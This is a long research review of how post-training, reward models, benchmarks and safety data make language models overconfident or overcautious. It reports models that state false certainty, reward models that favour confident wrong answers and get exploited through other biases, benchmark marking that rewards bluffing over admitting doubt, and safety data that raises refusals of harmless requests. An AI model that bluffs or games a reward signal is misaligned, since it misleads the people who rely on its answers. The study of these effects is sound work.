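The chat format also has an effect when someone asks a model to assess an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model a question with one of the four options as the answer. They either placed the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or had the user supply it.

Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage and 27 points when the model chose from labels such as "low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect was much weaker in the larger Llama model, whose stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points.

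This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, which would have favored the user's answers. The situation that inflates the model's confidence also arises in ordinary conversations, such as when a parent gets an answer about fluoride and then asks, "How sure are you?"

Presenting the answer as the user's own reduced the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. They recommend this as a fix that needs no retraining. The result is less impressive because three of the four options in each question were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would also have reduced the ECE. Even when the answer was presented as the user's, models' confidence in the four options added up to at least 135% on average, although only one could be right.

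### Does higher confidence reflect better answers?

The tuned models in the table were also about five percentage points more accurate than their base versions, so some of their added confidence was justified. The excess is clearer on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, used it to compare base and tuned versions of four Gemma 3 and three Qwen2.5 models. The base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, and the tuned ones between 0.33 and 0.66. The tuned model was slightly more accurate in three pairs and slightly less accurate in four.

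The largest Gemma model, for example, answered 49.4% of questions correctly before tuning and 47.8% after. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.04 to 0.48. If that whole gap is overconfidence, the tuned model's average confidence was about 96%. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, again with little change in accuracy.

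Both of these comparisons used the developers' finished models. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models themselves on public collections of instructions and example answers, then tested them on translated exam questions in up to 42 languages. On the 42-language test, all three were worse calibrated after tuning. Gemma 2's calibration error rose from 0.05 to between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1's rose from 0.02 to 0.07.

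In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, tuning raised the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The concern that safety training causes overconfidence on contested claims depends on a similar spillover, from plainly false claims to contested ones, but spillover between languages doesn't show that it happens between topics.

Mistral was an exception on a harder test in 29 languages, where its ECE fell slightly after tuning, from 0.15 to 0.13. The base version was already poorly calibrated on this test, and accuracy rose by several points after tuning.

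### Open-ended answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied questions that the model must answer in its own words. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that had the most common meaning. They ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

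Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation for the base models' good calibration. Base training scores a model on the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that when 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then improve its score by moving some probability away from that answer. Long training should make easy improvements like this one until none are left, which would leave the model calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between calibration and the absence of such improvements, but they assume that training finds them.

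The explanation holds only if a model can predict, before it writes a word, how its answers will be distributed. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to make that prediction for several Qwen models. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning broke the pattern, as expected, since a model working through a maths problem usually can't predict the result in advance. Base models that reasoned through maths problems became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, yet it made up much less than 100% of the samples. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on harder ones. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so we can't assume that a tuned model is overconfident on every task.

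### Can a tuned model still tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

If tuning only exaggerates a model's confidence, a temperature adjustment can correct it. Cox, Xu and colleagues found a different kind of damage in Llama 2 in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025). They sampled 12 short answers to each question and tested whether variation among the answers predicted errors. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more variation than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

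On trivia questions, the base model scored 87.5% and the chat version 79.2%. On a second set of factual questions, the scores were 77.8% and 68.1%. These scores depend only on which answers vary more than others, so making every answer less certain by a similar amount would barely change them.

Varying the wording of the question recovered some of the lost information. Using six wordings and taking two samples of each, again 12 in total, raised the chat model's scores to 83.6% and 73.1% but hardly changed the base model's. Part of the chat model's apparent certainty therefore depended on the exact wording. Anyone measuring a model's certainty about a contested claim should ask in several ways, because ten matching answers to one wording could make the model look surer than it is.

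### Which stage does the damage?

Comparing only a base model and a finished assistant can't show which stage of tuning affects calibration, but a few studies also tested the versions in between. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was fairly close to the base model in calibration. The version that was then trained on preferences, using direct preference optimization, was clearly miscalibrated. This fits their explanation, because only supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of score as base training.

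*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted the high-confidence errors of an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at each stage of training. The base model made about 62, and the count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The largest proportional increase came from supervised fine-tuning, which had done little harm to the Mistral model.

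Huang and colleagues' multilingual experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, which usually harmed calibration. The results are compatible if supervised fine-tuning keeps a model calibrated only on material that resembles its training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, a small Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning was trained further on the same tasks used for testing. Supervised fine-tuning brought the model's ECE to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and preference training on the same data did not fix the underlying problem. This repair requires correct answers to train on, which contested claims lack.

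### Merging and label smoothing

A developer who has both the base and the tuned model can merge them by combining their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, into an intermediate model. Hu and colleagues made a series of these merged models. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the model halfway between the base and tuned versions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 on MMLU-Pro, about half the tuned model's 0.53. It also answered 44.1% of questions correctly, more than either the base or the tuned model.

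However, it was worse at following instructions, scoring 47.5% against the tuned model's 77.1%. A blend that was nine-tenths tuned scored almost as high as the tuned model (76.2%), but its ECE was still 0.43.

Merging also weakens safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, the tuned Gemma model scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2. The blend that was nine-tenths tuned model scored 58.2, so it lost about two-thirds of the safety gain on this test but recovered only a fifth of the lost calibration. If one change in the weights had produced both the safety gain and the overconfidence, the two would probably have shrunk by similar proportions. This is only weak evidence of separate causes, because blending dilutes everything the model learned in post-training, and a toxicity test is a poor guide to how a model handles disputed facts.

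Label smoothing acts earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Normally the training target gives a probability of 1 to the next word in the example answer and 0 to every other word. With 10% smoothing, the next word gets slightly over 0.9 and all the others share the rest equally. The model's training score then gets worse if it pushes a word's probability to 1.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned three models on three instruction collections, with and without label smoothing. Smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Llama 3 8B's ECE, for instance, fell from 0.050 to 0.012 on one collection. Without smoothing, its ECE ranged from 0.038 to 0.113 depending on the collection, so the choice of collection mattered about as much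 as smoothing.

Smoothing helped less in small Llama models with large vocabularies. Huang and colleagues argue that such models already have trouble concentrating their probability on one word, so there is less overconfidence to prevent. A more important limit for disputed claims is that smoothing treats every example alike, whether it states a settled fact or an open question, so it can lower a model's confidence in general without teaching it which claims deserve doubt.

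### What the comparisons leave open

These studies support the claim that post-training raises a model's confidence beyond its accuracy. The evidence is strongest for answer probabilities on exam and trivia questions, mostly in open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The main commercial example with a published before-and-after figure is GPT-4, from 2023. The check on GPT-5.2 compared two ways of presenting an answer and involved no base model.

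These studies don't test whether safety data contributes to overconfidence, because none of them varied the safety data alone. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuning on general instruction collections, without special attention to safety, was enough to make a model overconfident.

These studies also don't show a larger effect on sensitive topics. In Tian and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA and only 0.024 on ordinary trivia. But TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out false answers, and a model that is equally sure everywhere will look more overconfident on questions that it gets wrong more often. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiments, the extra confidence in a model's own answers was smaller on TruthfulQA (8 to 11 points) than on MMLU. Neither study matched sensitive topics with neutral ones of similar difficulty.

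These results also don't test the claim that models lean towards official positions, because an ordinary exam question has one accepted answer and no official side to favor. The rival prediction, that safety training makes models hedge or refuse, could be true without affecting most of these results, because a researcher can read the probability of each answer letter even from a model that would have declined to answer in conversation.

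A base model's good calibration is also a doubtful standard for contested claims, because its training rewards it for predicting text. Most texts name the capital of France correctly, so a model that predicts them well also gives the right answer. On whether fluoride affects IQ, the model's probabilities could reflect how often people have written each answer, including people who never looked at the evidence. If half of those writers said yes, a probability of 50% would predict the text accurately but might still be a poor estimate of whether the claim is true.

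## Which parts of ordinary training make models sound surer?

Ordinary training can make a model overconfident even without any rules about misinformation. Human raters tend to reject answers that express doubt, reward models learn to score such answers lower, and reinforcement learning turns mild preferences into strong tendencies. Most tests also give no credit for "I don't know".

### How people respond to doubt

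In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama 2, on 284 exam questions. Most of their 49 prompts asked the model to say how certain it was. On average, 20% of answers contained a phrase of certainty, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a phrase of doubt.

Answers with a phrase of certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with a phrase of doubt and 75% for random guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but a reader who took "I'm confident" at face value would still have been misled almost half the time. Current models make fewer errors on such questions, so the 47% figure is out of date, though the experiments on how people read these phrases are probably less so.

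In one experiment, 25 people played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent. They saw only the opening words of the agent's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time both when the opening expressed certainty and when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model can therefore overstate its certainty by leaving out hedges, even if it never writes "definitely".

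Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds each, with feedback after every choice. When Marvin sounded sure only of its correct answers, players chose well in 97% of rounds. For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. These players chose well in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of later ones, even though Marvin's wording had become completely reliable. For a third group, Marvin instead expressed needless doubt about five correct answers, and players chose well in 98% of later rounds. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. Still, the results suggest that people recover more slowly from false certainty than from excessive caution.

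The researchers compared models at different stages of training to find where the confident wording came from. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the versions trained on human preferences did the opposite. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning also used more phrases of doubt, so the change seems to have come with preference training.

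The researchers also examined four public datasets in which raters chose between answers. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore favored plain statements over either kind of phrase, and readers in the trivia game treated plain statements as confident.

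These differences are small, and answer quality could explain part of them, since someone who writes "I'm not sure" is more likely to be wrong. One of the datasets, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless", also contains comparisons made for safety training, so this evidence isn't only about ordinary preferences.

### What reward models learn from these preferences

A reward model trained on such data can penalize doubt heavily. Zhou and colleagues tested one from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities, changing only the phrase that introduced the answer. Answers stated plainly scored 4.03 on average, those introduced with a phrase of certainty scored 0.82, and those introduced with a phrase of doubt scored −1.86.

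Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with numbers in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers, with one labelled as better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, for both the better and the worse answers. When the worse answer had a high number and the better answer a low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

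Their main fix is to train the reward model further on both answers in each pair, showing each answer once with high confidence and once with low, for four versions in total. The reward model learns to score the better answer higher when it comes with high confidence and the worse answer higher when it comes with low confidence.

An alternative leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant is training. The program removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

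reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 and states 90% confidence gets 3 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.8. An answer that scores 1 with the same confidence gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. High confidence now raises an answer's score only if that score was already above average.

Leng and colleagues isolated the effect of the main repair by training models on the same prompts with the original and the repaired reward model. For Llama 3 8B, the repair lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.096 to 0.027 on science questions and from 0.222 to 0.121 on commonsense questions. The error remained much higher on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, falling from 0.548 to 0.399. With the repair, accuracy stayed within a percentage point on the first two tests and rose about three points on TruthfulQA.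 Since only the reward model differed, the original model's bias must have caused part of the overconfidence.

The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning is less clear from their data. When Llama 3 answered directly, its ECE was lower after reinforcement learning on four of six tests. A Mistral model's ECE rose slightly on five of the six. On the four tests where Llama improved, its accuracy rose by more than its ECE fell, which suggests that it became more accurate without becoming less confident.

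The repair is also limited on contested claims, because it teaches the reward model to attach high confidence to whichever answer the preference data marks as better, which may not be the true one. If raters usually prefer the answer that fluoride is harmless, the repaired reward model would learn to attach high confidence to that answer, whatever the evidence.

### Do newer reward models and AI judges have the same bias?

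*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou's team had used, and the other four were much newer. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers but not others.

An ideal reward model would rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

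Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple correction. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over many hedged answers, then over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents hedging, and removing the activity along it reduced the bias in every model. Afterwards, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could rank the answers correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

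The correction can also remove useful information. In a related experiment with labels of low, medium and high confidence, the best reward model's preferred label correlated at 0.350 with whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions at full strength cut the correlation to 0.129, while removing them at half strength barely changed it. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the hedging correction, so its effect on the assistant's prose is unknown.

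According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several misleading but correlated signs of quality, such as length, agreement with the user and confidence. Suppressing one can lead training to exploit another, so a developer who penalizes long answers might see more flattery or more confident wording.

Researchers still check for assertiveness bias, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on a benchmark with a separate category for it. Language models used as judges often have a similar bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), several models scored job interview answers, and confident answers averaged 3.276 against 2.610 for hedged ones. But employers may value a confident manner in an interview, so the gap may not be purely an error.

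*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favored vague statements and jargon far more than people did. An answer can be vague without admitting doubt. For example, "Many factors influence how fluoride affects health" sounds authoritative but makes no specific claim, while "I'm not sure whether fluoride before birth affects IQ" is a direct answer about the state of the evidence. These reward models could therefore encourage empty generalities as well as false certainty.

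### How reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities

Reward models only score answers. To see how their preferences change an assistant's probabilities, it helps to look at what reinforcement learning from human feedback tries to achieve. It usually seeks a high reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty. In theory, the best balance is

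tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The "base probability" comes from the model at the start of reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning. Leng and colleagues rearrange the same relation to give the reward when they extend their repair to direct preference optimization.

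Suppose a model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers, the reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The first answer's share is multiplied by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39, which gives 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43. The second answer's share stays at 0.4. Rescaled to total 100%, the split is about 92/8.

The result depends heavily on β. With the same reward gap, a β of 1 gives an 80/20 split and a β of 0.25 gives 99/1. If both answers earn the same reward, the split stays at 60/40.

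Sharpening is useful when the correct answer gets the higher reward, because the model then gives that answer more often. It causes overconfidence when the reward gap is larger than the evidence justifies. If the answer with the higher reward is correct on 60 of 100 questions like this one, the original model's 60% confidence was well calibrated, and the tuned model's 92% is too high.

The formula also applies to wording. Suppose a model answers a question about fluoride with "there is probably no link" 60% of the time and "there is no link" 40% of the time. If the reward model scores the unhedged version 1 point higher, the tuned model will give that version 83% of the time. The increase comes from the higher score for unhedged wording, not from new evidence about fluoride.

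This calculation also helps explain why a temperature adjustment may not fully repair a tuned model. Turning 92/8 back into 60/40 requires a temperature of about 5.9. If the original split had been 90/10, the same reward gap would have produced about 98.5/1.5, and reversing that requires a temperature of only 1.9, so no single temperature can restore both splits. If the reward had favored the answer that started at 40%, that answer would have ended up ahead with 83%, and no temperature could put the other answer back in the lead.

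Real training doesn't reach this ideal balance exactly, and developers use different values of β and different reward scales. The formula is therefore better for predicting the direction of the change than its size in a particular assistant.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose training methods by how well the resulting models do on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests encourage bluffing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt. Any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure.

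"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

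Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this marking, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. They doubt that separate tests for made-up facts would be enough, because a model that expressed uncertainty could gain points on those tests but lose more on all the others.

This is an argument about incentives, and the researchers did not train models under different marking schemes to measure the effect. They also acknowledge that post-training reduces some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Right-or-wrong marking explains why a model would guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why the guess would sound confident. A grader that checks only the date should give "It was probably 1931" the same mark as "It was 1931".

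Language models that grade answers can reject correct ones because they are hedged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested this by giving model judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral form, but only 47.8% after the researchers added phrases expressing doubt. The acceptance rate of the larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

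Hedges had almost no effect on the human judges in that study, while the raters who chose between two answers preferred those without hedges. The difference in tasks may explain this. Raters choosing the better answer often don't know which is true, so they may use tone as evidence, whereas someone deciding whether an answer is correct can ignore its tone. Developers might therefore reduce the bias by having raters check facts before they state a preference.

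None of these benchmarks gives a model credit for recognizing that a question is unresolved. A model that has learned to commit to an answer on thousands of exam questions may also commit to one when a parent asks about fluoride. Kalai and colleagues' argument makes this plausible, but testing it would require asking models contested questions.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't rely on human raters' preferences, but it can still increase overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems using GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

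On problems from a hard maths competition, the model's average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less from answer to answer, so it was less useful for deciding which answers to check. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, measured by a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy.

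Most of the overconfidence was there before the training on checkable answers began, and that training made it somewhat worse. Ma and colleagues also tested a range of starting models on other competition problems, and every one had an ECE above 0.3. They call these "base models", but at least one, Qwen3-8B, had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that models trained only to predict text are usually well calibrated.

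When only correctness is rewarded, a model earns the highest reward by putting no probability on wrong answers. The researchers offer a proof that it must also put all its probability on a single answer, but that conclusion is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two correct solutions earns the same reward as one that always writes the same correct solution. On the training problems, the model's confidence would be justified, because it would always be right. Ma and colleagues argue that the near-certainty carries over to similar new problems, where a small change in the question can make the old answer wrong.

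*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of reward affects overconfidence. It trained three small models with several rewards. The reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and the pattern was similar across models and datasets. Rewards that also scored the model's stated confidence produced less overconfidence.

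### Learning from examples compared with optimizing a reward

In supervised fine-tuning, as in base training, a model scores best when its probabilities match how often each answer appears in the examples. But in reinforcement learning, if one answer earns a slightly higher reward on average, training can keep raising its probability towards 100% unless something such as the β penalty limits the increase.

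In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Xiaohu Xie and two colleagues at Amazon compared the approaches by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks. The last column gives the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
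| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

The starting model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell under all three methods, so this experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that optimizing a reward "induces overconfidence". The small improvements from reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization were largely due to higher accuracy.

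The difference affects how useful the model's confidence is. The researchers had the model look up documents on trivia questions whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the starting model searched rose only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

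*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning made confidence more reliable, while models trained with GRPO stayed almost as overconfident as the starting model, with confidence near 100% on most predictions. But the GRPO models were about 3% more accurate, probably because they could reason before answering, whereas the fine-tuned models learned only from final decisions. In Xie's experiment, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy. For maths and trivia, Xie's team fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, which preserved its way of reasoning. When they instead used the original written solutions to school maths problems, accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

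Supervised fine-tuning can also teach false certainty. It makes a model well calibrated only if each answer appears in the examples about as often as that answer is correct. If every example about a disputed health claim is a firm denial, a model that learns the examples perfectly will firmly deny the claim every time.

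## Does safety training itself add to the overconfidence?

No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without safety data and compared how certain the two versions sound about contested claims. A few experiments come close. In the one that best isolates the effect of safety data, the data made a model worse at reporting claims it disagreed with, but most of the problem remained without it. Other experiments show that safety data makes models refuse more harmless requests. Neither result shows how firmly a model would answer a contested question, such as a parent's question about fluoride.

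### From a written rule to a changed answer

A written rule against misinformation affects a model indirectly. The developer turns it into instructions that human raters or an AI grader use to compare answers. The developer then uses their choices to train a reward model or directly in preference training, and the model's wording shifts towards that of the chosen answers.

DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, is an early example. It had 23 published rules, including one against promoting belief in conspiracy theories. Raters tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind used these judgements to train a model to estimate the probability that an answer broke a rule. It then used reinforcement learning to lower this probability and raise a separate score for how much people liked the answer.

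Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever Meta had marked a prompt as risky or the safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a health question marked as risky, a more informative answer would therefore earn a higher reward only if the safety model scored it higher.

For Llama 3, Meta wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta checked all new safety data against the guideline and used both a language model and human editors to revise older examples to match. A developer can therefore set the tone of a whole safety dataset, and could presumably do the same for expressions of doubt. Meta also found that examples bought from vendors could contain errors and inconsistencies, particularly where a safety policy was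 nuanced. A rule for contested claims would have to be nuanced, since it must treat "fluoride harms the brain" differently depending on the dose and the time of exposure.

Suppose the raters' instructions include the rule "don't spread health misinformation" and illustrate it with the claim that vaccines cause autism. A rater then compares two answers about fluoride, one stating that fluoridated water is safe for children's brains and the other that the effect of exposure before birth is unclear. A rater who isn't a toxicologist may well choose the first as the safer answer. The reward model may then learn to favor firmness or agreement with health authorities as well as accuracy.

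Zahraei and colleagues tested the reward model from the public Tülu 3 pipeline on pairs of responses to a document, where one response reported the document's claim accurately and the other altered it. The model scored the accurate response higher in 97.5% of pairs on frontier science, 68.3% on scientific misinformation, and 50.0%, which is chance level, on health and safety misinformation.

The researchers had written these responses from templates to keep length and style constant. When they used model-written summaries instead, the reward model showed no significant preference in either direction on safety topics. The model-written summaries that altered a claim were often fluent corrections, and the reward model may have scored them highly for their quality. In both tests, the reward gave the model little incentive to report a dubious health claim accurately.

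Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training of an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was always an accurate summary of a disagreeable document. This raised the share of such documents that the model reported faithfully from 74.1% to 86.7%. The researchers did not check whether the retrained model had become less safe.

### An illustration with invented costs

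A rule that looks sensible could produce false certainty. In a simple model with illustrative numbers, a developer assigns a penalty of 9 points for crediting a false health claim and 1 point for dismissing a true one.

Suppose crediting a false claim does nine times as much harm as dismissing a true one, and let p be the probability that a claim is true. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − p) from crediting the claim and p from dismissing it, so dismissing it does less expected harm whenever p is below 90%.

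A grader with only these two options would therefore prefer a flat denial of a claim that is 60% likely to be true, because the denial has an expected penalty of 0.6 and crediting the claim has one of 3.6. If the reward reflected this 3-point gap, a model that began evenly split between the two answers would end up denying the claim about 95% of the time, even though the claim is more likely true than false. The 95% figure comes from the formula for reinforcement learning given earlier, with β set to 1.

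A third option is a hedged answer, such as "the evidence is mixed", which has a fixed penalty h whether or not the claim is true. The grader prefers the hedge when h is lower than both other penalties, which happens when p is between h and 1 − h/9.

| Cost of a hedge | Grader prefers to dismiss | Grader prefers to hedge | Grader prefers to credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 90% | never | above 90% |
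| 0.6 | below 60% | 60% to 93% | above 93% |
| 0.3 | below 30% | 30% to 97% | above 97% |
| 0.05 | below 5% | 5% to 99.4% | above 99.4% |

If the grading rule treats a hedge as lending credence to the claim, the penalty for hedging is high and hedges disappear. If it treats hedging as the safe choice, the penalty is close to zero, and the grader favors hedging even on a claim that is 99% likely to be true. The same 9-to-1 penalties can therefore produce either false certainty or false balance.

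Suppose a hedge counts as half an endorsement, with a penalty of 4.5 if the claim is false and 0.5 if it is true. Its expected penalty is then the average of those for endorsing the claim and dismissing it, so it can never be lower than both. The rule therefore preserves hedges only if it gives them some separate credit.

Both ways of scoring hedges have real counterparts. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models on labelled falsehoods and lists linguistic patterns typical of misinformation, including hedged assertions such as "Some experts believe" and false balance such as "While most scientists say X, others argue Y". A grader who applied this list strictly would penalize a fair description of a field in which most scientists say X and others argue Y. Rules against giving unqualified medical advice, by contrast, can make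 "please ask your doctor" the answer least likely to be penalized for almost any question.

The model also predicts that language models will lean towards official positions. The heavy penalty applies to claims that look like misinformation, which official bodies have usually rejected. If exaggerating an official reassurance carries no similar penalty, the penalty for writing "there may be a risk" will be higher than for writing "there is no risk".

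A 9-to-1 ratio may be reasonable for the claim that drinking bleach cures infections, because someone who believes it could die. The error comes from applying the same ratio to every claim that sounds similar, and from making graders choose between endorsing and denying a claim when the accurate answer does neither.

### Training with and without safety data

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Zahraei and colleagues on how models summarize documents. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which fitted what models believe in one document and conflicted with it in the other. The gap is the difference in how often a model reports the two kinds faithfully, so a model that faithfully reports 95% of the fitting documents and 75% of the conflicting ones has a gap of 20 points.

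The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model twice, once on the full Tülu 3 data and once on the same data after a classifier had filtered out the safety examples. The table gives the gap in percentage points. "Open and value questions" covers frontier science, politics, and historical and moral judgements.

| Training stage and topic | With safety data | Without safety data |
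|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning: safety topics | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: facts and maths | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: open and value questions | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Preference training: safety topics | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Preference training: facts and maths | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Preference training: open and value questions | −0.9 | 0.2 |

After preference training, removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, a little under a fifth of the gap. The paper calls safety supervision "a primary driver" of the problem on these topics, but its figures support the weaker conclusion that safety data contributes to the problem and something else causes most of it.

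Safety training may still have influenced the other four-fifths. Many of the remaining examples in such datasets were written or judged by other language models, which have usually had safety training themselves. A firm correction of a health claim could therefore enter the data in an ordinary question-and-answer pair that no classifier would flag.

The filter also lowered the model's scores after supervised fine-tuning, from 67.4 to 59.5 on general ability tests and from 88.2 to 49.6 on safety tests. A cleaner experiment would replace the removed examples with harmless ones, to keep the amount and variety of training the same.

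The near-zero gap on open and value questions doesn't rule out overstatement there, because a model that overstated its certainty equally on two opposite claims would also have a gap of zero.

Two finished Tülu 3 models were compared, one with the usual supervised fine-tuning and one with a version that left out the safety data. When they summarized documents on open and value questions, the model without safety data weakened the claim's wording in 35 of 306 cases (11.4%), for example by turning "confirmed" into "claims". The model with safety data did so in at most 23 (7.5%). We would expect a difference in this direction if safety training reduced hedging, but chance could explain it. It is also not clear that more hedging was better, since the documents stated their claims without hedges.

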